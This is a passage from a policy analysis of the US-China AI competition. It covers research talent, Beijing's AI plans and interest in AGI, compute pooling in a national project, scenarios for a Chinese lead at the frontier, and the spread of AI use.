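Chinese labs can also be very small. Qian estimates that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If it also paid an eighth as much per person, its wage bill would be less than 1% of Anthropic's. China's large supply of researchers therefore doesn't necessarily give its best labs more researchers than American labs have.

### China's growing supply of researchers

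China educates far more potential researchers than the United States. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Digital Science counted 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the same article.

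Counts of research papers vary more. Graylin credits researchers in China with over 40% of the world's AI papers, while The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 23.2%. Both figures measure quantity, which is a weak guide to a country's ability to build frontier models.

DeepSeek is the usual example of what researchers trained in China can do. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* claims that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's breakthrough model. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found a more mixed picture. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The same was true of only ten of the 31 people who contributed to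 all seven papers.

The 80 DeepSeek authors with some American experience were also the most cited. China can clearly train frontier researchers itself, but DeepSeek has benefited from American training. Johnston and Zegart add that most of the authors who trained in the United States went home. But researchers who stayed at American labs were unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper, so this doesn't show that Chinese researchers in general tend to return.

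American immigration policy makes it easier for China to keep its graduates. According to Ma and Yang, the share who stay is higher partly because of better jobs in China and partly because of American visa restrictions, including a 2020 order that barred some Chinese graduate students. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe long visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists that often failed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt the government had racially profiled them. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States, from China and elsewhere, fell by 89%.

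Several authors want the United States to change its policy. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) proposes a special visa category for AI researchers. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, accepts that technology theft is a real risk but prefers tighter controls in sensitive fields to sweeping restrictions. China is also restricting movement. InfoCom reports that new rules let Beijing stop citizens from leaving, for months or years, if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's technological security.

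### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI Futures Project argues that even a large Chinese advantage in talent would not outweigh the American advantage in compute. It expects new methods to leak between labs before either country gains much from them. It also thinks the United States is probably ahead in methods, because Western models from around the time of DeepSeek-R1 probably offered more performance for their price. It isn't sure which country will have the advantage in talent, since China has more people but the United States recruits from the whole world. The American position would weaken if fewer foreign researchers came.

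AI Futures Project's main argument is that researchers need computing power for experiments, so adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In its model of AI systems that do research, making the workforce 1,000 times larger and every worker as good as the best human researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter.

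This conclusion doesn't follow from those two numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a constant power a. Then 1,000^a = 25, so a is about 0.47. Twice as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.47, or about 1.4, and four times as many by a factor of about 1.9. Those gains are much smaller than a factor of 25, but they would make a noticeable difference to a country half a year behind.

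The exponent could be lower or higher than 0.47. Part of AI Futures Project's 25-fold gain comes from better researchers, so the effect of numbers alone should be smaller. But the project doesn't assume a power law, and if computing power becomes a tighter limit as the workforce grows, the first doubling would add more than later ones. A small advantage would then be worth more than the formula suggests.

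AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. In a standard economic model, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends a share on each input equal to that input's exponent. Labour's share is one seventh, which would give it an exponent of about 0.14. That is probably too low for research, because some of OpenAI's compute serves customers.

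| China's talent advantage | Speed-up if the exponent is 0.47 | Speed-up if it is 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2025) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 2 times (AI Futures Project's low case) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3.6 times (active researchers, Digital Science) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 times (AI Futures Project's high case) | 1.9 | 1.2 |

China's advantage is large if one counts all active researchers but small if one counts conference authors, so how much talent matters depends as much on who is counted as on the exponent.

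AI Futures Project's broader conclusion holds up better. Suppose that multiplying researchers and compute by the same factor multiplies the speed of progress by that factor. With the higher exponent for talent, a country with four times its rival's researchers but a sixteenth of the compute would still improve its methods less than half as fast. It would need about 24 times as many researchers as its rival to keep pace. Leaks between labs would reduce the effect of both advantages.

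The value of China's students also depends on when AI starts to accelerate research. According to VnEconomy, The Economist projected that twice as many AI experts would work in China as in the United States by 2028 if current trends continued. If AI systems take over much of the research in 2027 or 2028, as AI Futures Project expects, many of China's students will start their careers just as human researchers become less important. If automation takes until the 2030s, China will have years to benefit from their work.

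## What the Chinese state wants from AI and whether it could run a national project

Dozens of companies share China's scarce chips, money and AI researchers. The state could try to overcome these shortages by pooling the country's compute and researchers in a single national project under its direction. Whether Beijing would start one depends on what it wants from AI. Its published plans focus mostly on industry and national security, and only recent ones mention more general AI.

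### Beijing's plans from 2017 to 2030

Beijing's long-term goals for AI date from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The council aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence and help officials maintain social stability, partly by detecting shifts in public mood early.

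The 2017 plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. In early December 2026, the industry ministry put the figure at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. By the ministry's count, China has met the target four years early. But an industry can reach that size by selling robots and factory software, so the figure is a poor measure of whether China leads in frontier models.

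The next major policy dealt mainly with the use of AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers six fields, from science and industry to public services and international cooperation. The targets are a "penetration rate" of over 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Amar Ujala's *चीन का मिशन एआई* points out that Beijing has not explained how it will measure this.

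*From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) links this policy to China's slowing economy, which the government hopes AI will make more productive. The population is also shrinking and ageing, and *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (enikos.gr, relaying reporting by The New York Times) describes plans for robots to take over work as people retire.

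The *15th Five Year Plan*, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In the plan's strongest language, Beijing promises "unconventional measures" for chips and a few other technologies. In AI, it wants more efficient model training, better agents and robots, and exploration of "pathways towards general AI". The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises the military's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

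### Whether the leadership is racing for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several leading American labs are openly trying to build it. Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders share that goal, and the answer affects how urgently US officials feel they have to race.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and government, rather than AGI. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, reads the five-year plan similarly. The plan's Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI and puts less stress on human-like intelligence than American definitions do. The government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching over several years but doesn't want companies to make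 it their only goal.

Even so, official interest has grown. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as frontier research, under brain science instead of AI.

Some state-backed researchers are pursuing AGI by a different route from the large language models that American labs favour. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan, involving Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Its backers plan to extend it nationwide. An analyst who looks only for very large training runs could underestimate China's interest in AGI. But the project is also useful for robots, which Beijing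 wants regardless of its interest in AGI.

The labs are more openly ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to create AGI, and Alibaba also talks about AGI. An essay in the journal American Affairs finds that Chinese researchers disagree about the right path for AI and that some share the common American view that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. These statements are good evidence of what the labs want, but a founder who needs to attract researchers has reason to announce a grand goal whatever the government's view.

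Security officials have used stronger language. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, so at least some officials consider very powerful systems possible. Neither statement commits the government to building AGI first. A security minister would want strong AI for espionage, cyber defence and weapons even if he thought AGI was decades away.

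China's spending on chips is similarly ambiguous, because AGI and the use of AI in every factory and hospital would both require a large supply of them. Chan compares the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. State funds and banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more for AI in 2025, according to enikos.gr.

Other writers point to China's treatment of workers as evidence that it is not racing. The New York Times reported that the government has publicised court rulings that protect employees from replacement by AI. If companies can't dismiss the people whose work they automate, they have less reason to buy AI, and AI developers earn less. This shows that Beijing will accept slower adoption to keep society stable. But it is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI, because a government that expected AI to take over most work soon would have even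 more reason to reassure workers.

Beijing's priorities also partly reflect China's shortage of compute and capital, as Chan notes. If China had as many chips as the United States, its leaders might take more interest in AGI.

### Why Beijing refused the H200

The best evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI is that it effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington became willing to license them. McGuire estimates that these imports could have provided more compute in 2026 than China's own factories. A government that expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, would have had a strong reason to accept the chips.

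One explanation for the refusal is that Chinese chipmakers need customers. The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, and companies that could buy H200s would have little reason to put up with Huawei's less reliable software. Without those customers, Huawei would earn less and find fewer of the faults in its software. According to Chan, export controls have already pushed Chinese labs to work with domestic chipmakers so that their models and chips run well together.

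The refusal also fits a wider set of incentives that Charles Sun of Yale describes for DigiChina. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when government bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for electricity. Z.ai adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before Beijing finished the plan, because large public contracts now effectively require it.

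Beijing also has reason to doubt that American chip supplies would last. Washington restricted H20 sales and then allowed them again within months. A company that built its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply if the policy changed again.

When Beijing refused the H200, Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. The refusal has become more damaging since the American rule on remote access took effect in November 2026. If Beijing now allowed large imports, that would suggest it had become more worried about falling behind in the next year or two.

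The decision is better evidence of when Beijing expects AGI than of whether Beijing wants it. If AGI is likely to arrive in the 2030s, building up a domestic chip industry first is a sensible way to compete for it.

### The national project in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a Chinese national AI project. In a later explanation of the scenario's numbers, the group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

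These national totals are divided among many companies. AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world total at about 15%, not all of it used for AI, and OpenAI's at 5% to 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. A model's strength depends on how much compute a single project can use, so a country with fewer chips could in principle take the lead by concentrating a larger share of them in one project.

In AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling its compute in 2026. By 2027 it has put two thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world total, into one project. American compute remains split among companies, but the leading company's share grows to between 15% and 20% of the world total, which is 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project has. AI Futures Project considers these assumptions generous to China because they include weak enforcement of export controls and very fast pooling in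 China with almost none in the United States.

The table below repeats the calculation with newer figures for China from ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, keeping the other assumptions the same. The last column uses the formula to convert the compute ratio into a lag, assuming that both sides have equally good methods.

| | China's share of world compute | Share in the project | American leader's advantage | Expected lag |
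|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 15% | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times | 2 to 3 months |
| April 2026 count | 14% | 9% | 1.6 to 2.1 times | 2 to 3 months |
| April 2026 count without rented chips | 9% | 6% | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 4 to 5 months |

The last row is the most realistic. Foreign companies own the rented chips, and after the November rule few could legally provide a Chinese state project with much compute. Even if China pooled every chip on its own territory, it would have 9% of the world's compute, well below the 15% to 20% that AI Futures Project expects one American company to have.

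The American figures are less certain because the shares for Google and OpenAI date from 2024 and 2025. If the best American lab in 2026 has a share like OpenAI's earlier 5% to 10%, a Chinese project with 6% could roughly match it. The result therefore depends on how concentrated American compute has become, as well as on what China does.

China's share of the world's compute is also shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make more compute in 2026 than ChinaTalk counted in the entire world, and that Huawei will add far less. If both companies' output were added to the April figures and smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the share located in China would fall from 9% to roughly 7%. Two thirds of China's compute would then be less than 5% of the world's total.

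Pooling could still help China considerably. The formula gives a 12-month lag for a 16-fold compute gap, and pooling would cut that to four or five months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs already make up much of that lag by learning from American ones.

### What pooling would cost

The calculation treats all compute as interchangeable, but China has a mix of chip types. The figures below come from ChinaTalk's count and leave out rented chips.

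| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 27% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | 11% |
| Chips from nine other Chinese companies | 203,000 | 11% |
| Smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 12% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 6% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 101,000 | 6% |
| AMD chips | 22,000 | 1% |

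Nvidia and Huawei chips are hard to combine in one large training run because they need different software and the slowest chips can hold up the rest. If the project used only Nvidia chips for its main training run, it could draw on at most about 4.5% of the world's compute. If it used only Huawei chips, it could draw on at most about 3.5%. It would also have to collect the chips from many owners and run the smuggled Nvidia chips without Nvidia's servicing.

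This problem is less serious because a lab doesn't need all its chips for one training run. A project could train its largest model on the best Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for experiments. The H20s have fast memory, so they could run the finished model. The project's researchers would still have to maintain several versions of their software.

Pooling would also take chips away from current AI users. Corvino estimates for ChinaTalk that serving users takes 77% of the compute China needs for its current work. If a project took two thirds of this compute and did all the country's training itself, the remaining third could provide less than half of today's services. That would conflict with the AI Plus targets. If Corvino is right that most of China's chips are idle at any given time, a project could start with some of those.

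A single project would also reduce competition between labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba now try different methods and copy whatever works. A state project could support several teams, but its managers would have to choose which ideas got enough compute for a full test, and a wrong choice would affect the whole country. Beijing's policies currently favour variety. AI Plus supports research along several technical paths, and a manufacturing policy translated by CSET calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

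Finally, a national project would probably need much more secrecy than Chinese labs have now. AI Futures Project argues that if a government isolated AI researchers on a military base and banned their phones, many would quit. Beijing can stop people from leaving the country more easily than Washington can, but it can't make them do their best work. DeepSeek has used open publication to attract researchers, and a secret project would lose that advantage.

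### Steps towards a project so far

*AI 2027* has China begin pooling its compute in 2026. Beijing's published plans are more modest. The *15th Five Year Plan* provides for "feasibility studies" on very large AI computing clusters and for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina that the scheduling system is mainly meant to reduce waste. Local governments built many data centres without checking whether anyone needed them, and state-owned companies often run small ones of their own. Only about 28% of computing in China happens in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The system would send work to data centres with spare capacity. That suits many separate jobs but not a single training run, whose chips usually need to be close together. The system could still help a future national project by showing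 officials where the country's chips are.

Other parts of the five-year plan move away from central control. Ben Murphy of CSET, also in DigiChina, notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods, partners and budgets in state-funded research. Sun finds that the government influences companies through subsidies and contracts, without ordering them to build particular models.

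The political idea behind a national project dates back to at least 2017, when a State Council plan praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings, although the plan also said the market should lead. Xi Jinping praised the same ability on a visit to a Beijing technology park in February 2026, according to enikos.gr. Beijing's city government gives AI companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, which supports many firms instead of combining them.

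China has run successful state programmes under foreign pressure before. Hindustan Times' *How US-China AI rivalry is pushing China's tech industry forward*, citing Fortune, lists three. China developed its own nuclear and missile technology after Soviet experts left in the 1960s, began the BeiDou navigation system after the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, and built the Tiangong space station after American law excluded it from the international one. In each case, as with the effort to make advanced chips, China was trying to build something another country had already shown to be possible. But a project to catch up in AI would have a much faster-moving target, and one to overtake the United States would have no foreign model to follow.

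Outsiders might not notice if Beijing did start a national project. In one hypothetical scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, China's most powerful model stays inside labs and ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours. Early signs might include several leading labs no longer publishing research, or sudden shortages of computing power for ordinary customers. But the November rule could also cause shortages, so shortages alone would be weak evidence.

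## How China could come to lead at the frontier

Epoch AI reports that every model to set a new high on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Even a national project that pooled China's chips would probably have less compute than the leading American company, so something else would have to change before China could lead. AI progress could be slow enough for China's chipmakers to catch up, or the United States could weaken its export controls or slow its own labs. China could also steal American models, Taiwan's chip factories could stop supplying the world, or a Chinese lab could find a method that needs much less compute.

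Some of these changes would produce only a brief or narrow lead. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors, but that China was unlikely to gain a lasting lead as soon as it wants. Kimi K3's win in front-end coding in July 2026 fits the description of a brief or narrow lead.

### Slow progress until the 2030s

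AI Futures Project expects the United States to win because it thinks AI-driven acceleration will begin by 2028. It concedes that a start in the 2030s would favour China, which might by then make enough chips to benefit from its cheap and plentiful electricity. The group also thinks the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement of export controls stays weak.

More recent work on chipmaking machines suggests a later date. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that China imported about 90 advanced deep-ultraviolet machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of this type. Brown calculates that if China learned to build all the other equipment itself and used every machine it already has for AI chips, making no phone processors, its AI chip output would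 still be only about a tenth of America's through 2035.

Brown thinks China could approach parity in chipmaking in about ten years if it keeps importing machines at the same rate. That would require American growth to taper off while China accelerated and gave priority to AI. A Chinese lead based on compute would therefore be possible in the mid-2030s, not 2030. Brown argues for banning exports of these machines to China, as the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would do, and his estimates imply that a ban would work. He also expects that China won't be able to mass-produce good enough machines of its own until some time in the 2030s.

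All of this may come too late if transformative AI arrives soon. Anthropic expects it by 2028 and likens it to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that recent evidence suggested faster progress than forecasters had expected.

### Weaker export controls

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls, stops chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls, and Chinese labs keep learning from American models.

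Anthropic is inconsistent about the second outcome. In the introduction, it describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself their models are still a few months behind. In that scenario, China gains its advantages by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

A rough calculation supports the more modest version. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. If four companies split the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. The sale would also raise the compute located in China from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 4.8 million. Zakaria puts the American total at more than 30 million, so the United States would have about six times as much compute as China, down from about 17 times. The formula that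 converts compute ratios into months then gives a lag of eight months instead of 12. If distillation still saved Chinese labs about six months, they would be nearly level. Distilling American models becomes less useful as Chinese labs catch up, so they would need another advantage to move ahead.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which include government support for American AI exports as well as measures that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its forecast also came before the November rule on remote access and the company's new defences against distillation. If both work, the second scenario has become less likely.

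The United States could still reverse course, or enforce its rules badly. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that were just below the export limits. But it also gives an example of successful enforcement, in which Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after American pressure led Malaysia to require permits for AI chip exports. AI Futures Project thinks a few hundred million dollars more for enforcement would be enough to preserve the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has a total budget of about $200 million.

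Beijing would also have to accept the chips. In December 2025 McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but Beijing then held back the H200 too.

### An American slowdown

Dario Amodei argues that American labs can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Their current lead would allow a pause of about seven months, or nine if we include the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models.

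This reasoning assumes that Chinese labs would keep improving at the same speed without new American models to learn from. The newsletter essay *America First* points out that some people who fear being overtaken also say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If they are right about the copying, a slowdown in the United States alone might slow AI everywhere, even without a treaty.

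*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese models are more likely to be the product of repeated copying than of independent innovation, because they have stayed a few months behind American models since early 2025. But a steady ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce a steady lag, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

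How long China would need to overtake depends on its starting point and its speed. Let L be the lag in months, c the speed of Chinese progress and s the speed of American progress during the slowdown, with both speeds measured as shares of the recent American pace. The number of months China needs is then:

T = L / (c − s)

If c is no greater than s, China never catches up. L could be the current lag of about seven months, or the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates it would be if China couldn't follow American labs. During a complete stop, Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up. To go further, they would have to rely on their own compute and methods, so the longer lag is probably the better value for L.

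China's speed would depend on its supply of chips. If its training compute only doubled each year while its methods improved threefold, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year, compared with a recent American rate of about 15-fold. Since capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, China's rate of progress relative to the recent American rate, c, would be ln(6) / ln(15), or about two thirds.

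| China's speed | American labs | Months until China draws level (L = 7) | Months until China could pull ahead alone (L = 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent American pace | Stop completely | 7 | 13 to 14 |
| Two thirds of that pace | Stop completely | 10 to 11 | 20 |
| Recent American pace | Half speed | 14 | 27 |
| Two thirds of that pace | Half speed | 42 | 81 |

A six-month pause would therefore leave China behind in every case. The United States could lose its lead if it stopped completely for more than a year, while slowing to half speed would take at least two years to have the same effect. The estimates in the last column may be too long, because Chinese labs could use models as good as the best American ones to speed up their own research. The assumptions about chips and methods would also become unreliable over several years.

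The effect also depends on what American labs slow down. Parrack proposes limiting the compute they spend on research while they continue to acquire chips and serve customers. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match the rival's total compute with less than 30% of its own. If it capped its research compute at twice the Chinese level, it would still move faster. American labs would also have the chips to speed up again if China passed them, so China's lead might not last.

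If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months of safety tests, the best public Chinese model would soon be only about a month behind the best public American one. But Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer for new American models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen. Outsiders who counted only public models could wrongly conclude that China was catching up.

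Vagle (2026) likewise argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to American fears in the late 1950s of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

A long American pause in AI development seems unlikely for now. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, according to the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). OpenAI has paused some training and cancelled a release over safety concerns, but these steps were too brief and involved too few labs to show how China would respond to a national slowdown.

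### Theft of weights or research secrets

A thief who copied an American lab's weights could run and alter its best model without repeating the training. Stolen research secrets would show the thief how to train the next model. Theft could therefore eliminate China's lag much faster than distillation, which captures only part of what a model can do.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take it overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he says frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need government help.

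However, theft would at first only bring China level with American labs, which would still have more compute for the next model. Parrack estimates that, with equally capable models, a 3.5-fold compute advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast. If progress followed research speed, a Chinese lab that caught up through theft would be nearly six months behind again after a year. It could avoid this only by stealing repeatedly, getting more compute or finding better methods.

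Stealing a model would help China most during an American slowdown. If the stolen model eliminated China's lag, even a short pause could put China ahead. Parrack sees this as a reason to use a slowdown to improve security. It is also a reason to secure model weights before a long slowdown begins.

### The loss of Taiwan's chip supply

Almost all advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply. In *Out of Ammo*, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States is increasingly ill-equipped to deter or defeat either, partly because its war with Iran has severely depleted its munitions. They have reason to stress the danger, because they are urging Congress and the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap drones and other weapons within two years.

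In a war over Taiwan, American companies would lose much more new compute than Chinese ones, because Nvidia depends on TSMC while Huawei now gets its logic dies mainly from Chinese factories. But China would lose compute too. 80,000 Hours expects American chips that China buys, rents or smuggles to provide about two thirds of its compute by the end of 2027. The war would probably also end China's imports of chipmaking machines.

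If a war over Taiwan stopped chip production, the chips already in use would remain, and the United States has far more of them. If the US stock stayed at 30 million H100-equivalents while Chinese factories added 1.5 million a year, roughly what they might make with Chinese memory in 2028, China would need almost 19 years to catch up. It would need about two years if its factories made 12 to 18 million a year, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. A war before 2030 would therefore be more likely to slow AI everywhere than to give China an early lead. China could still benefit if the war delayed decisive advances until Chinese factories had expanded.

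China also could not count on capturing and running TSMC's factories. AI Futures Project notes that the factories depend on equipment from the United States and its allies, who could refuse to supply parts and servicing.

### A method that needs less compute

A Chinese lab could also move ahead by discovering a much more efficient way to train AI. In a July 2026 report cited in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs' heavy use of Nvidia chips with a leaner Chinese approach. But Chinese labs can afford far fewer experiments to find such a method. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

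The improvement would have to be very large. Suppose a lab with a sixteenth of the American compute found a method 50 times as efficient as existing ones. It would have about three times the effective compute of its American rivals, which is a lead of only five months under the formula. Once American labs copied the method, their advantage in chips would put them ahead again.

The lead could last if the method stayed secret, which rarely happens, or if extra compute made little difference to it, which would break with the trend of the past decade. That is possible, but there is no good basis for predicting when it would happen.

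### Timing and early signs

The routes differ greatly in how soon they could change the balance and how much warning they would give. The dates below combine the published forecasts with the calculations above.

| Route | When it could matter | What outsiders might see early |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | A compute-based lead in the mid-2030s | Continued imports of lithography machines, fast growth in Chinese memory output, little AI-driven acceleration by 2028 |
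| Weaker controls | Near-parity by about 2028 | New export licences, Beijing's approval of large H200 orders, very large Nvidia data centres in China |
| American slowdown | A lead about 13 to 20 months after a complete stop | A law or public agreement, then Chinese models that keep improving without new American ones |
| Theft | Parity soon after the theft | Possibly nothing, or a sudden jump in skills that are hard to distil |
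| Loss of Taiwan's chips | Probably the 2030s | A blockade or war, followed by a halt in new chip supplies |
| New method | At any time | A Chinese model far stronger than its training compute would predict, or leading labs that suddenly stop publishing |

Weaker export controls and model theft would mostly help China catch up with the United States, so they are more dangerous when combined with an American slowdown. The US government can track large chip shipments and would know about an American slowdown, but it might not learn of a theft until after China had used the stolen model to catch up.

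## How China could lead in the use of AI without the best models

Every route to a Chinese lead at the frontier requires a large change, such as an American slowdown or a much bigger supply of chips. Some analysts think China could lead in the use of AI without such a change, by using good but not leading models more widely than any other country. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will win the AI competition, while China is betting on cheap models, fast adoption and AI in physical products.

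Chinese companies can use AI in their own factories and offices, which would make China's economy more productive. Developers in other countries can also build on Chinese models, which would mainly help those countries' economies but might give China influence over them.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

The main academic support for this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy. He thinks they shift economic power towards the country that adopts them most widely, even if another country invented them. Adoption depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, so he puts the most weight on education and training.

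*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the historical cases in Ding's book. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy.

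The reviewers also raise problems with applying the theory to AI. The benefits of general-purpose technologies can take decades to appear, and such technologies are hard to identify in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If AI systems could adapt themselves to each industry, a country would need fewer engineers to adopt AI, and the country with the best models and most compute might also adopt it fastest.

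Ding writes in his reply to the reviews that the United States is well placed to win the contest over AI diffusion, so people who use his theory to predict a Chinese lead disagree with him. The theory is also about domestic productivity, and Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that it had less bearing on other sources of influence, such as prestige. The popularity of Chinese models abroad could still matter, but his historical cases don't show that it would.

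### Several races at once

Chan told Congress that China's AI industry is running several races, in efficiency, adoption and integrating AI into the physical world. Chinese labs save compute partly through quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run with only four binary digits for each parameter, although some research finds that such extreme compression makes models worse.

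Efficient models make wide use affordable. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI* cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost an average of $0.03 per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable is much stronger, so a customer saves that much only on tasks that both models can do. But many business tasks, such as sorting customer messages, don't need a frontier model.

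Publishing model weights also helps adoption. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) presents the practice as a deliberate Chinese strategy. Graylin instead attributes it to competition between companies with different motives. For example, Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models.

American export controls may also have encouraged the use of open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how often developers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. This is only a correlation, and strong new Chinese models could have produced some of the increase.

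### How widely foreigners use Chinese models

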